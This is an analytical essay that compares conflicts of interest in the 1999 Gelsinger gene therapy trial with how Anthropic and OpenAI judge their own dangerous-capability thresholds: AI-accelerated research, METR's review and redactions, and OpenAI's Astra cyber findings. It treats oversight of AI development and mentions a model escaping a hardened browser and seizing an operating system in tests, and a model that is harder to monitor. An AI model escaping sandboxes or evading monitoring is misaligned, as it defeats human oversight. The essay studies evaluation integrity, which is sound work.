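The dispute over consent was largely about the results from three monkeys. In October 1998, during work on a separate cancer trial, the institute gave one monkey the type of vector used in the OTC trial, at about 17 times the highest human dose. Two others, given related vectors, developed a severe clotting disorder, and the researchers had to put them down. The institute called the surviving monkey's illness mild, but the FDA described symptoms of the same clotting disorder. The OTC team discussed the results, decided that they added nothing to what the regulators already knew, and planned to include them in the next annual report. The team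 didn't change the consent form, and Wilson later agreed that it should have.

In January 2000, the FDA suspended all of the institute's gene therapy trials. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Govt suspends U gene therapy research* (2000) reported that the agency feared similar failings could put patients in the other studies at risk.

### Genovo and the limits on Wilson's role

Wilson had helped to found Genovo in 1992, shortly before Penn recruited him, and the company had the right to market his gene therapy discoveries. According to Steinbrook, in *The Gelsinger Case*, Genovo was paying Wilson's institute more than $4 million a year by 1999. Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of the company and Penn held 3.2%. (Wilson himself puts his limit at less than 30%.)

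In August 2000, eleven months after Gelsinger's death, the Seattle company Targeted Genetics agreed to buy Genovo with its own stock. Wilson was to receive shares worth about $13.5 million at the time, and Penn about $1.4 million. The shares then fell steeply, and Wilson maintains that he made far less. His stake may have looked larger in 1995, when Penn approved the arrangement. Internal university papers used in Robin Fretwell Wilson's *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010) implied that it was then worth $28.5 million to $33 million.

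Penn's conflict of interest committee had asked beforehand how Wilson could avoid being conflicted in decisions that affected Genovo, and a draft of its minutes included the question of liability if a patient died. The committee let him keep his shares on the conditions that they carried no vote, that he neither worked for Genovo nor sat on its scientific advisory board, and that he gave up his share of royalties from its products. The consent form disclosed that Wilson, Penn and Genovo had "a financial interest in a successful outcome", but gave no amounts. Penn said that Wilson had no part in recruiting patients, obtaining their consent or treating them.

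These terms were strict for the time. They kept Wilson away from Genovo's management and from the patients, but they didn't cover the decisions that later caused trouble. Wilson was a co-investigator and also the trial's sponsor, meaning that he answered to the FDA for it. He helped to design the trial, change its protocol and analyse its results. He also had the final say on what a warning sign meant, and by his own account the decision not to report the monkey results at once was ultimately his.

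A good result in the trial could have raised Genovo's value, as Wilson has since accepted. He first argued that the shares were irrelevant, because Genovo didn't sponsor the trial and OTC deficiency was too rare to make anyone rich. But reporters for the *Washington Post* found that other companies had put tens of millions of dollars into Genovo for ways of delivering genes to the liver and lungs, and that Wilson considered OTC deficiency an ideal test of delivery to the liver.

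### The settlement and Wilson's account

The federal government settled its civil case in February 2005, on terms given in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). Penn paid $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center, where Wilson's collaborator Mark Batshaw worked, paid $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and he had to complete training and three years of supervised clinical work before he could work without restriction. Batshaw and Steven Raper, the surgeon who treated the subjects, accepted three years of lighter restrictions. Nobody admitted wrongdoing. The government alleged false statements to funders, regulators and ethics boards and a failure to obtain proper consent, but its summary of the allegations doesn't mention Genovo.

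The settlement also required Wilson to write an article about what he had learned, which he published in 2009. He advises researchers to treat the protocol as a contract and follow it literally, and to report any result they are unsure whether to report. He suggests that an outside advocate might take part when patients give consent. In 1999 he had written that the prospect of financial gain played no role in any clinical decision. Ten years later he concluded that financial influence can be "insidious and very difficult to rule out", including in his own trial.

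Wilson's change of mind isn't evidence that the shares affected him. The idea for the article came out of settlement talks, where some contrition was to be expected, although he states that no agreement limited what he could say. His proposed rule is also odd given his own case. It would bar people with a financial stake from conducting or auditing a trial but let them help interpret its data, provided that someone without a stake had the final authority. Much of the trouble in his trial lay in interpretation, so the rule would depend mostly on that person to prevent similar trouble.

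### What the equity explains

No investigation found that money caused the errors. Steinbrook goes further and writes that there is no evidence the financial interests had any relation to Gelsinger's death. The shares may not have caused the errors, and the errors may not have made the death foreseeable. Halting the trial in 1998 would have saved Gelsinger, but he died of an immune reaction unlike anything in the earlier subjects, so the liver readings that should have stopped the trial did not predict it.

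Most of the misstatements made the treatment look safer, and most of the rule violations allowed the trial to continue. If the errors came only from carelessness, some should have been false alarms. But the FDA's inspectors were looking for failures that put subjects at risk and had little reason to list mistakes on the side of caution, which weakens this argument. Still, a form that lists zero adverse effects when each of the first three subjects had some is hard to attribute to chance alone.

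Equity could explain a lean toward good news, but scientific ambition could explain it equally well. Wilson writes that academic scientists depend on their colleagues' recognition for grants and promotion, and that belief in a technology can make it hard to describe its limits objectively. In Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), he recalled that he and others "were drawn into the simplicity of the concept". Even a scientist with no shares would have badly wanted the trial to continue after spending years on this vector.

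The team said it continued because the liver toxicity looked tolerable. The toxicity was temporary, and Wilson told the magazine that animal work had led them to expect it. The strongest support for this explanation is that the FDA, whose reviewers presumably owned no part of Genovo, had the liver data and still approved the last group. But the agency had received the data late and had not seen the new monkey results. Even if the team did find the toxicity tolerable, ambition or equity could be the reason it judged that way.

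Weak oversight explains other parts of the record, such as the missed blood tests. The institute's quality assurance group never had more than seven people, who covered most of the compliance work for up to seven trial programmes, and each research nurse oversaw as many as three protocols. Penn's four ethics boards had a staff of five. Other institutions were failing too. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH received nearly 700 reports of adverse events in gene therapy trials, some of them about earlier deaths. Understaffing also helps to explain why nobody corrected the summaries, but not why they were so positive.

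Equity would have given a shareholder reasons to stop the trial as well as to continue it, because a death was about the worst thing that could happen to a gene therapy company. Suppose that a halt would certainly cost him an amount *S*, and that a death, which has probability *p* if the trial continues, would cost him *D*. Continuing is in his financial interest only if *p* × *D* is less than *S*. If a death would cost him ten times as much as a halt, he should want to stop once he thinks *p* is above 10%. A team that believed in a hundredfold safety margin would have put *p* far below that, so the shares probably did favour continuing. But this depends on the estimate of *p*, which wishful thinking can lower without anyone noticing.

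I think that some kind of partiality is likely and that nobody can say how much of it came from the shares.

 Ambition alone could have produced nearly every error on the FDA's list.

An email in which someone weighed a pause in the trial against Genovo's next round of funding would have come close to settling the matter. Robin Fretwell Wilson, who had Penn's internal papers on the Genovo deal, still notes that a conflict doesn't prove an effect on judgment, and that such proof will probably never exist unless the researcher confesses. Even a confession would be weaker evidence than it seems, because people who read evidence wishfully don't usually know they are doing it.

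Comparisons would have been more informative. The NIH had 372 gene therapy trials on its register, and someone could have checked whether teams with equity broke stopping rules or reported late more often than teams without it. Someone could also have given the anonymised liver readings and the stopping rule to specialists with no connection to Penn and asked whether they would have halted the trial. If nearly all had said yes, the team's interpretation would need a special explanation. But separating the effect of money from that of ambition would also require scientists who were as attached to their own inventions as Wilson was but owned no shares in them.

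### How well the trial matches a dangerous-capability evaluation

A trial of benefit, such as the simufilam trials, is arguably a better clinical match than the Gelsinger trial. In form, a dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of efficacy, because it checks whether the product has a particular effect. It also takes the same kind of effort as showing that a drug works, since the testers have to bring out the model's best performance.

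AI developers and Wilson's team have similar incentives, because a weak test would give either of them the answer they want. The result a tester hopes for probably matters more to how equity might bias their judgment than the form of the question does.

In a phase 1 trial, somebody has to decide after each dose whether the results allow a higher one. AI companies make similar decisions as they release more capable models, and they too may meet an elbow, where a small step up abruptly changes what a model can do. Gelsinger's trial had a written stopping rule, as the companies have capability thresholds. The rule's clause on Grade II effects allowed work to resume once everyone accepted an explanation. Wilson's institute made the vector, tested it on animals, ran the trial and checked its own compliance. Medicine usually separates these roles, so Wilson is a closer counterpart to an AI company's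 staff than the ordinary hospital investigator is.

The trial also shows that a precise threshold isn't enough unless someone acts on it, although vague thresholds leave more room for bias. Nobody disputed that one subject's liver enzymes had reached 7.9 times the normal limit, or that this was Grade III under the protocol. The prescribed decision was also clear, but the trial went on.

The analogy fails in several places. Wilson held up to 30% of a small company built on his own discoveries, whereas most AI staff own a tiny fraction of a very large one. The warning signs in his trial were injuries to people who had received the product. An AI evaluator usually has only a test score or a transcript and has to guess how much harm the model would cause in use, which leaves more room for wishful thinking.

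Unlike an AI company that approves its own releases, Wilson's team also answered to an outside regulator, the FDA, which could halt its work. But the FDA did so only after a death. It had earlier approved the sixth group while relying on Wilson's team to report new results. Its authority may even have reassured the researchers, who could treat its approval as a second opinion.

An AI evaluator has no patient, which is probably the largest difference from a clinical investigator. In Penn Almanac's *Report of Independent Panel* (2000), outside experts whom Penn had asked to review the institute advised that equity in clinical trials might be unwise even if it had no practical effect. Penn later turned this view into limits on investigators' holdings. The experts based their advice on the duty to put patients first, and they contrasted new therapies with investments in computer technology, which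 "involve no responsibilities for patient care". But the people whom a dangerous model might harm have not signed even a flawed consent form, so this contrast doesn't obviously justify a laxer rule for AI.

Errors are also easier to discover when patients are identifiable. Gelsinger was a named patient with a medical chart, and his death brought in inspectors who found the earlier breaches. His father, Paul, defended the researchers for months until he learned at a public NIH meeting that the therapy had never worked in anyone. The family's lawsuit uncovered Penn's internal papers. If an AI company misjudges a warning sign and strangers are harmed months later, it may be much harder to trace the harm back to the evaluation.

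## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anyone with the liver readings could have applied the stopping rule in the Gelsinger trial. Anthropic's rule on AI that speeds up AI research is much harder to apply, because the company has to judge how fast its models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI. In August 2026 it judged that it had not reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and put the speed-up at 1.9 times, against a threshold of 2. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold. If equity biases how people read unclear evidence, the bias should show in a case like this.

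### The wording of the threshold

AI that helps to build better AI could make progress too fast for anyone to check. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A model that does a large share of the coding and experiments speeds up the arrival of the next model, which does an even larger share, and each round leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

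In October 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* gave two ways of reaching the threshold. One was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The other was a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts gains in how efficiently developers use it. The world's most capable model would have to gain as much effective compute in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Yearly gains multiply, so if an average year brought a tenfold increase, reaching the threshold would take a hundredfold increase in one year.

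By February 2026 the policy's threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could refer either to the pace at which AI capabilities improve or to the productivity of the researchers who improve them. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and said the edit didn't significantly change the policy's substance. But the choice of meaning mattered, because some of the company's heaviest users of AI had already reported in late 2025 that their productivity had doubled. If the threshold referred to productivity, Anthropic might have had to consider it met before the policy's new version came out.

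*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the current definition, which still gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first now requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires that the company "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would take two at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

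The first route is far more demanding than it was in 2024, when automating one junior job would have been enough. People who wanted to avoid crossing a threshold might well make such a change, but so might people who had concluded that the old test was poor because a model could match a junior researcher without speeding up research very much. The second route no longer has its fixed baseline of 2018 to 2024, so it resembles a primary endpoint much less than it did.

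### Turning progress into a number

Anthropic measures the pace with its own version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores on many standard tests into a single scale. The pace of progress is the slope of the line when the company plots each model's score against time. Rodriguez says the slope roughly doubled around October 2025.

METR's estimate compares the slopes before and after that date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the result as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, it neither establishes nor rules out a doubling. If the interval is read as a spread of probability around 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. METR's overall judgment, which also drew on other evidence, was less precise. It put the pace at about twice the earlier one, but would not be surprised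 by 1.3 or 3 times.

So a statistician could not prove either that progress had doubled or that it hadn't. A trial protocol settles in advance which of these the researchers must show. Anthropic hasn't fixed its evaluations in advance, so whoever makes the judgment also chooses which claim has to be proved. Because the central estimate is so close to 2, that choice practically decides the answer.

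The baseline matters nearly as much. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on the index until late 2025, then 15 for a while because of new training methods that owed little to AI, and now gain 19. The current pace is 1.9 times that of the first period but only 1.27 times that of the second. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress without AI help, which could be either period, depending on how long "extended" is. The example is plausible, since Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the speed-up of 2025 had come from factors other than AI, and METR agreed that other causes probably played a large role late that year.

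The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted, and that METR's best guess is that about 80% of today's speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is short of a doubling. But the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part, so other causes can make up the rest.

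The index can overstate or understate progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that it may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period. The estimate could turn out too low if Anthropic automates more of its research and progress speeds up again. Ten points near the top of any such index may also not represent the same amount of progress as ten points near the bottom, so "twice as fast" depends partly on the scale's design.

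### What staff reported about their own speed

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them. Their estimates have climbed steeply:

| Model in use | Speed-up or productivity gain that staff reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 (power users) | median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| Claude Mythos, spring 2026 | about 4 times |
| Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | about 6 times |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times |

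The first figures come from the Opus 4.5 system card, as relayed by wunan in a LessWrong forum post that also records doubts that they were credible. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. Power users are also a poor sample of the staff, because people who find a tool unhelpful tend not to become power users. The last two figures come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which reports that the October average was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

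It isn't obvious what a fourfold gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation, which is that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it had no AI but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

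Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. In November METR considered informal staff polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. These pointed the other way, since a twelvefold speed-up would suggest that Anthropic was well past the threshold. METR called the polls very weak evidence too, because staff had answered them with little effort and a gain for an individual doesn't translate into the same gain for the company. METR discounted the staff's impressions both when they were reassuring and when they were alarming, roughly as one would hope an evaluator with no stake would do.

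A simple calculation supports METR's second reason. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half to waiting for experiments that take as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its original time, so it runs about 1.85 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast assistant would only double its pace. The real share of waiting time isn't public, but the calculation shows that the staff's twelvefold figure and METR's 1.9 could both be right, so the gap between them doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated.

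Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it still requires assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that standard economic models then imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own view and notes that colleagues disagree. In a simple version of such a model, the gain depends heavily on the role of coding. If research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much research. If it grows with the cube root, it means twice as much. These estimates all describe gains for researchers, a reading of "doubling" that the policy now excludes.

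### From "less than a factor of 2" to a declared crossing

The public record of 2026 runs as follows. (A prospectus is the document in which a company describes itself and its risks to people who may buy its shares.)

| Date | Document | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report, covering the period to 15 July | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times; no doubling declared |
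| Before 5 November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice an acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | First amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausible that Anthropic had crossed by 15 July |
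| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Threshold met |

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction than in February, because its models had become too good for its best task-based tests to tell them apart. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A month later, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI was doing. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*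 explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

METR's review of the August report is the most awkward document for Anthropic. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner writes that, by METR's calculation, the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" is accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the figure was comfortably below 2.

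Yet METR didn't conclude that Anthropic had got the threshold wrong. It considered an earlier crossing plausible, but said that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by 15 July. METR staff differ on what happened after that date. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, as saying that the threshold looked crossed from her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy.

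Anthropic based its declaration of 10 November on different grounds from any of these estimates: "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than what it had observed from current models. This explains how the company could clear Mythos 5.2 one day and declare the threshold met the next. The policy sensibly allows for expectations, because a benchmark trend records research that has already happened, and a company that waits for the trend to become unmistakable will prepare too late. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

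### What Anthropic blacked out

METR had unusually good access. Between 12 August and 29 October it saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys, forecasts for a future model and records of work that AI had done on its own. It also held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

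METR submitted about 100 pages, and Mowshowitz quotes its statement that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The reasoning behind the 80% attributed to AI and the analysis of what might slow progress are largely gone. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data. An outside expert therefore can't check a disputed finding in the normal way, by looking at the same evidence and seeing whether she reads it the same way.

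Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are respectable, but they justify the same redactions, so nobody outside can tell how much each contributed. Every shareholder in the company also has the commercial reason.

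The redactions probably did not make Anthropic look slower or safer overall than METR judged it to be, since METR published its central conclusion unaltered. But they removed some of the support for that conclusion from the public version. A sceptical reader of that version may reasonably think that 1.9 is a fragile number from one index. METR has seen the redacted material and presumably has more confidence in the number.

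The forecasts for future models matter most here. Zinner points out that METR listed them among the material it could not share, and five days later Anthropic made a determination based on its expectations for future models. The public can learn that the company expects a doubling, but not why. In August, an outsider with access could at least recalculate a set of measurements, as METR did when it arrived at 1.97.

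METR's independence is limited. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, knew the most about measuring the acceleration. They collected data for METR, did analysis and commented on its work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. Even so, much of what METR knows about Anthropic came through people who presumably own shares in the company. That is hard to avoid when only insiders understand the data, and there's no sign that these two slanted anything. But agreement between METR and Anthropic is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that gathered their evidence separately.

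### Why the judgments differed

It is unclear which way equity would bias reporting against this threshold. Shareholders in a drug trial all want the drug to work without harming patients, but faster AI research is both the danger the threshold is meant to catch and something investors may be paying for. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A shareholder focused on growth would want to report more acceleration, while one concerned about regulators, security costs and delays would want to report less. If any result can be attributed to the shares, no result is evidence that they had an effect.

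A more specific version of the hypothesis does better. It holds that the most profitable position may be to advertise the acceleration while denying that it has crossed the threshold that brings obligations. Anthropic's conduct in August and September fits this fairly well, since it gave striking figures about how much work Claude does and said the threshold had not quite been reached. But an honest company could easily have said the same things. Claude can lead a quarter of the research work without doubling the pace of progress, for the same reasons that a twelvefold personal speed-up is compatible with 1.9. The obligations are also lighter than the phrase "capability threshold" suggests, so Anthropic has less motive to deny crossing it. Zinner describes plans for intensive monitoring of AI development, ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether models behave as intended,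 along with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. None of the steps he describes is a halt to research.

The ambiguity of the measure explains more of Anthropic's reading than equity does. People at METR, which had no evident financial interest in the answer, looked at the private figures and mostly leaned the same way as Anthropic's own researchers about the position in July. If equity were driving the company's reading, the two groups would probably have disagreed about that. Their disagreement was over a smaller matter, how the public report described the evidence.

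Newer data probably account for most of the movement in the autumn. The August report covered the period up to 15 July and already discussed an unreleased system, Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Mythos 5. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. According to Infobae, METR said that its 1.9 exceeds the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. This also helps to explain why people who could see only released models were slower to notice. But newer data can't explain the difference over August, because METR derived its 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures for the earlier period. It is also unclear why the September card then gave "at least 1.5", which is consistent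 with 1.97 but far less informative.

Caution about making large claims could have had the same effect. Scientists learn not to announce a result until the evidence is strong, and a company that says its AI is doubling the pace of research invites accusations of hype. This habit protects the public when the claim is about a drug's benefits, but it puts them at risk when the claim is about a danger, because a danger that hasn't been proven yet is easily mistaken for one that doesn't exist yet. People without shares in Anthropic made the same kind of error. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If outsiders underestimated the speed-up by more than the company did, whatever lowered their estimates could also have lowered the company's.

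Secrecy doesn't explain the August report's wording very well, since a rival couldn't learn how to go faster from a single overall figure, and Anthropic let METR publish one in November. Perhaps nobody at the company had done METR's calculation, or someone had but distrusted the result. Or perhaps staff preferred a less worrying phrase, whether because of equity, loyalty to the company, dislike of alarming headlines or something else. I'd guess that ambiguity and newer data explain most of the episode, and that motivated interpretation, if there was any, mainly affected the wording. We could learn much more from a comparison of the private and public drafts that gave the reason for each change, but only Anthropic could provide one.

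### The prospectus as an outside check

Anthropic declared the threshold met nine days before its shares were due to start trading. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica* gives 18 November as the planned date for setting the price and 19 November for the first trades. For shareholders on the staff, this was about the worst time to release bad news about safety, so on its face the timing counts against the simple story that people with equity hide danger.

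The admission counts for less on inspection. As the growth-minded shareholder would point out, a finding that AI is doubling the pace of Anthropic's research may not be bad news for the share price. METR had also published five days earlier, so investors could already read that the company was at 1.9 and that an evaluator thought a July crossing of the threshold plausible. Continued silence would have looked worse than an admission. Anthropic deserves some credit for that pressure, because it invited METR in and, as McCandlish says, began the process earlier in the year. But it made the admission quietly. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The original prospectus had over 90 pages of risk factors, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, and a reader could easily miss one changed paragraph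 in the second amended version.

Securities law may also explain the timing. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated or omitted something important, and they generally don't have to prove intent to deceive. Courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. Anthropic's revisions closely fit these rules. In October it warned that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it dropped the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Lawyers would advise changes like these whatever the evaluators thought, and the company's lawyers may have influenced the wording more than its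 scientists did.

This makes the declaration weaker evidence that equity leaves judgment untouched, because the people who made the judgment faced a penalty for leaving things out. But it suggests that the penalty works. The August report, which Anthropic wrote for the public under its own policy, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The prospectus, which it wrote for investors under threat of liability, disclosed an earlier failure to notice acceleration and then a crossing of the threshold. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy, but investors learned the answer first, from the prospectus.

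Securities law has gaps as a check on safety judgments. It protects people who lose money on shares, so a danger to anyone else counts only to the extent that it could affect the share price. It applies to companies that sell shares to the public, so it constrained Anthropic much less in 2025. It also penalises omitting a risk far more than overstating one, which encourages companies to list every conceivable danger in language too general to act on. In Cassava's case, the regulator took four years to act on the misleading account of the memory tests, and by then two large trials of the drug were under way.

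The law bars Anthropic from misleading investors about whether it expects a doubling, but doesn't require it to publish the forecasts behind that expectation. The SEC, which reviews such filings, has no staff whose job is to rerun a capability index. If the determination had gone the other way on 10 November, with the same forecasts and redactions, outsiders could have compared it with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval is consistent with either answer.

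## OpenAI's release decisions from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's record is more useful for distinguishing findings from decisions than Anthropic's November finding, which didn't oblige Anthropic to hold back any model. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI rated several models and each time had to choose whether to sell them. Some of its findings went against its commercial interest, but in most of those cases it still released the model, or sold a similar one within weeks.

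### Testing time in 2024 and 2025

The early complaints were about rushed testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing unnamed employees, reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week. The model had launched that May, and according to the report, staff had planned the launch party before anyone knew the test results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the paper that the team had completed the tests, but that this wasn't the best way to do them.

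In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to do testing that had once taken months. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities had surfaced only after two months. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, warns that evaluators often work under intense time pressure and so make more mistakes, citing the Financial Times report and another newspaper's reporting.

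OpenAI's defence is partly reasonable, since a script can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But a week of testing can't find a capability that appears only after a skilled person has worked with the model for two months. When the launch date is already fixed, the release decision comes before the finding and limits the evidence for it. An evaluator could have tested GPT-4o scrupulously all week and still have produced a finding that let the launch go ahead on time. Nobody has shown that the tests missed a dangerous capability in GPT-4o, so the episode is evidence about the process more than about its result.

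Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which more clearly separated findings about a model from the decision to release it. Until then, OpenAI had retested models with their safeguards on and could not release any that still scored "high". It dropped that method because it considered it flawed. Staff now write one report on what a model can do without safeguards and another on whether the safeguards suffice. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by OpenAI's leadership for one-year terms, judges both. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model. They can decide without the group, but the board can reverse the decision.

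### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of strong test results. A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal.

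| 2026 | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical | Pause Astra work that falls short of new security controls |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards suffice | Release soon, with advanced cyber features restricted |
| 3 September | Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor | Begin the release |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra falls short in alignment tests | Shelve the October release |
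| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cyber | Release |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the September finding. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that involves writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

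These results are alarming, but a browser and an operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI could have argued from the published evidence that Astra fell just short of the definition, but it didn't. (It may also have had unpublished results.) This counts against the idea that the company interprets every ambiguity in its own favour.

The order of events looks less good. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 18 August, still describes the update as planned. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical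 and that the safeguards were good enough.

A sceptic could say that the finding came too late to halt anything. OpenAI can answer that it had treated Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August, had paused work that fell short of the new controls, and had restarted the run only when those controls were in place. It had also accepted significant burdens, including monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. That is a fairly good answer on substance, but the same company wrote the standard, judged that it had met it and released the model, all within four weeks.

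### Who has to prove what

The phrase "cannot rule out" matters because it determines whom unclear evidence counts against. In this table, "effect" means a drug's benefit or a model's dangerous capability.

| Evidence | Drug: the sponsor must prove a benefit | AI: someone must prove a danger | AI: the company must rule a danger out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect clearly present | Approval | Restrictions | Restrictions |
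| Unclear | No approval | Release | Restrictions |
| Effect clearly absent | No approval | Release | Release |

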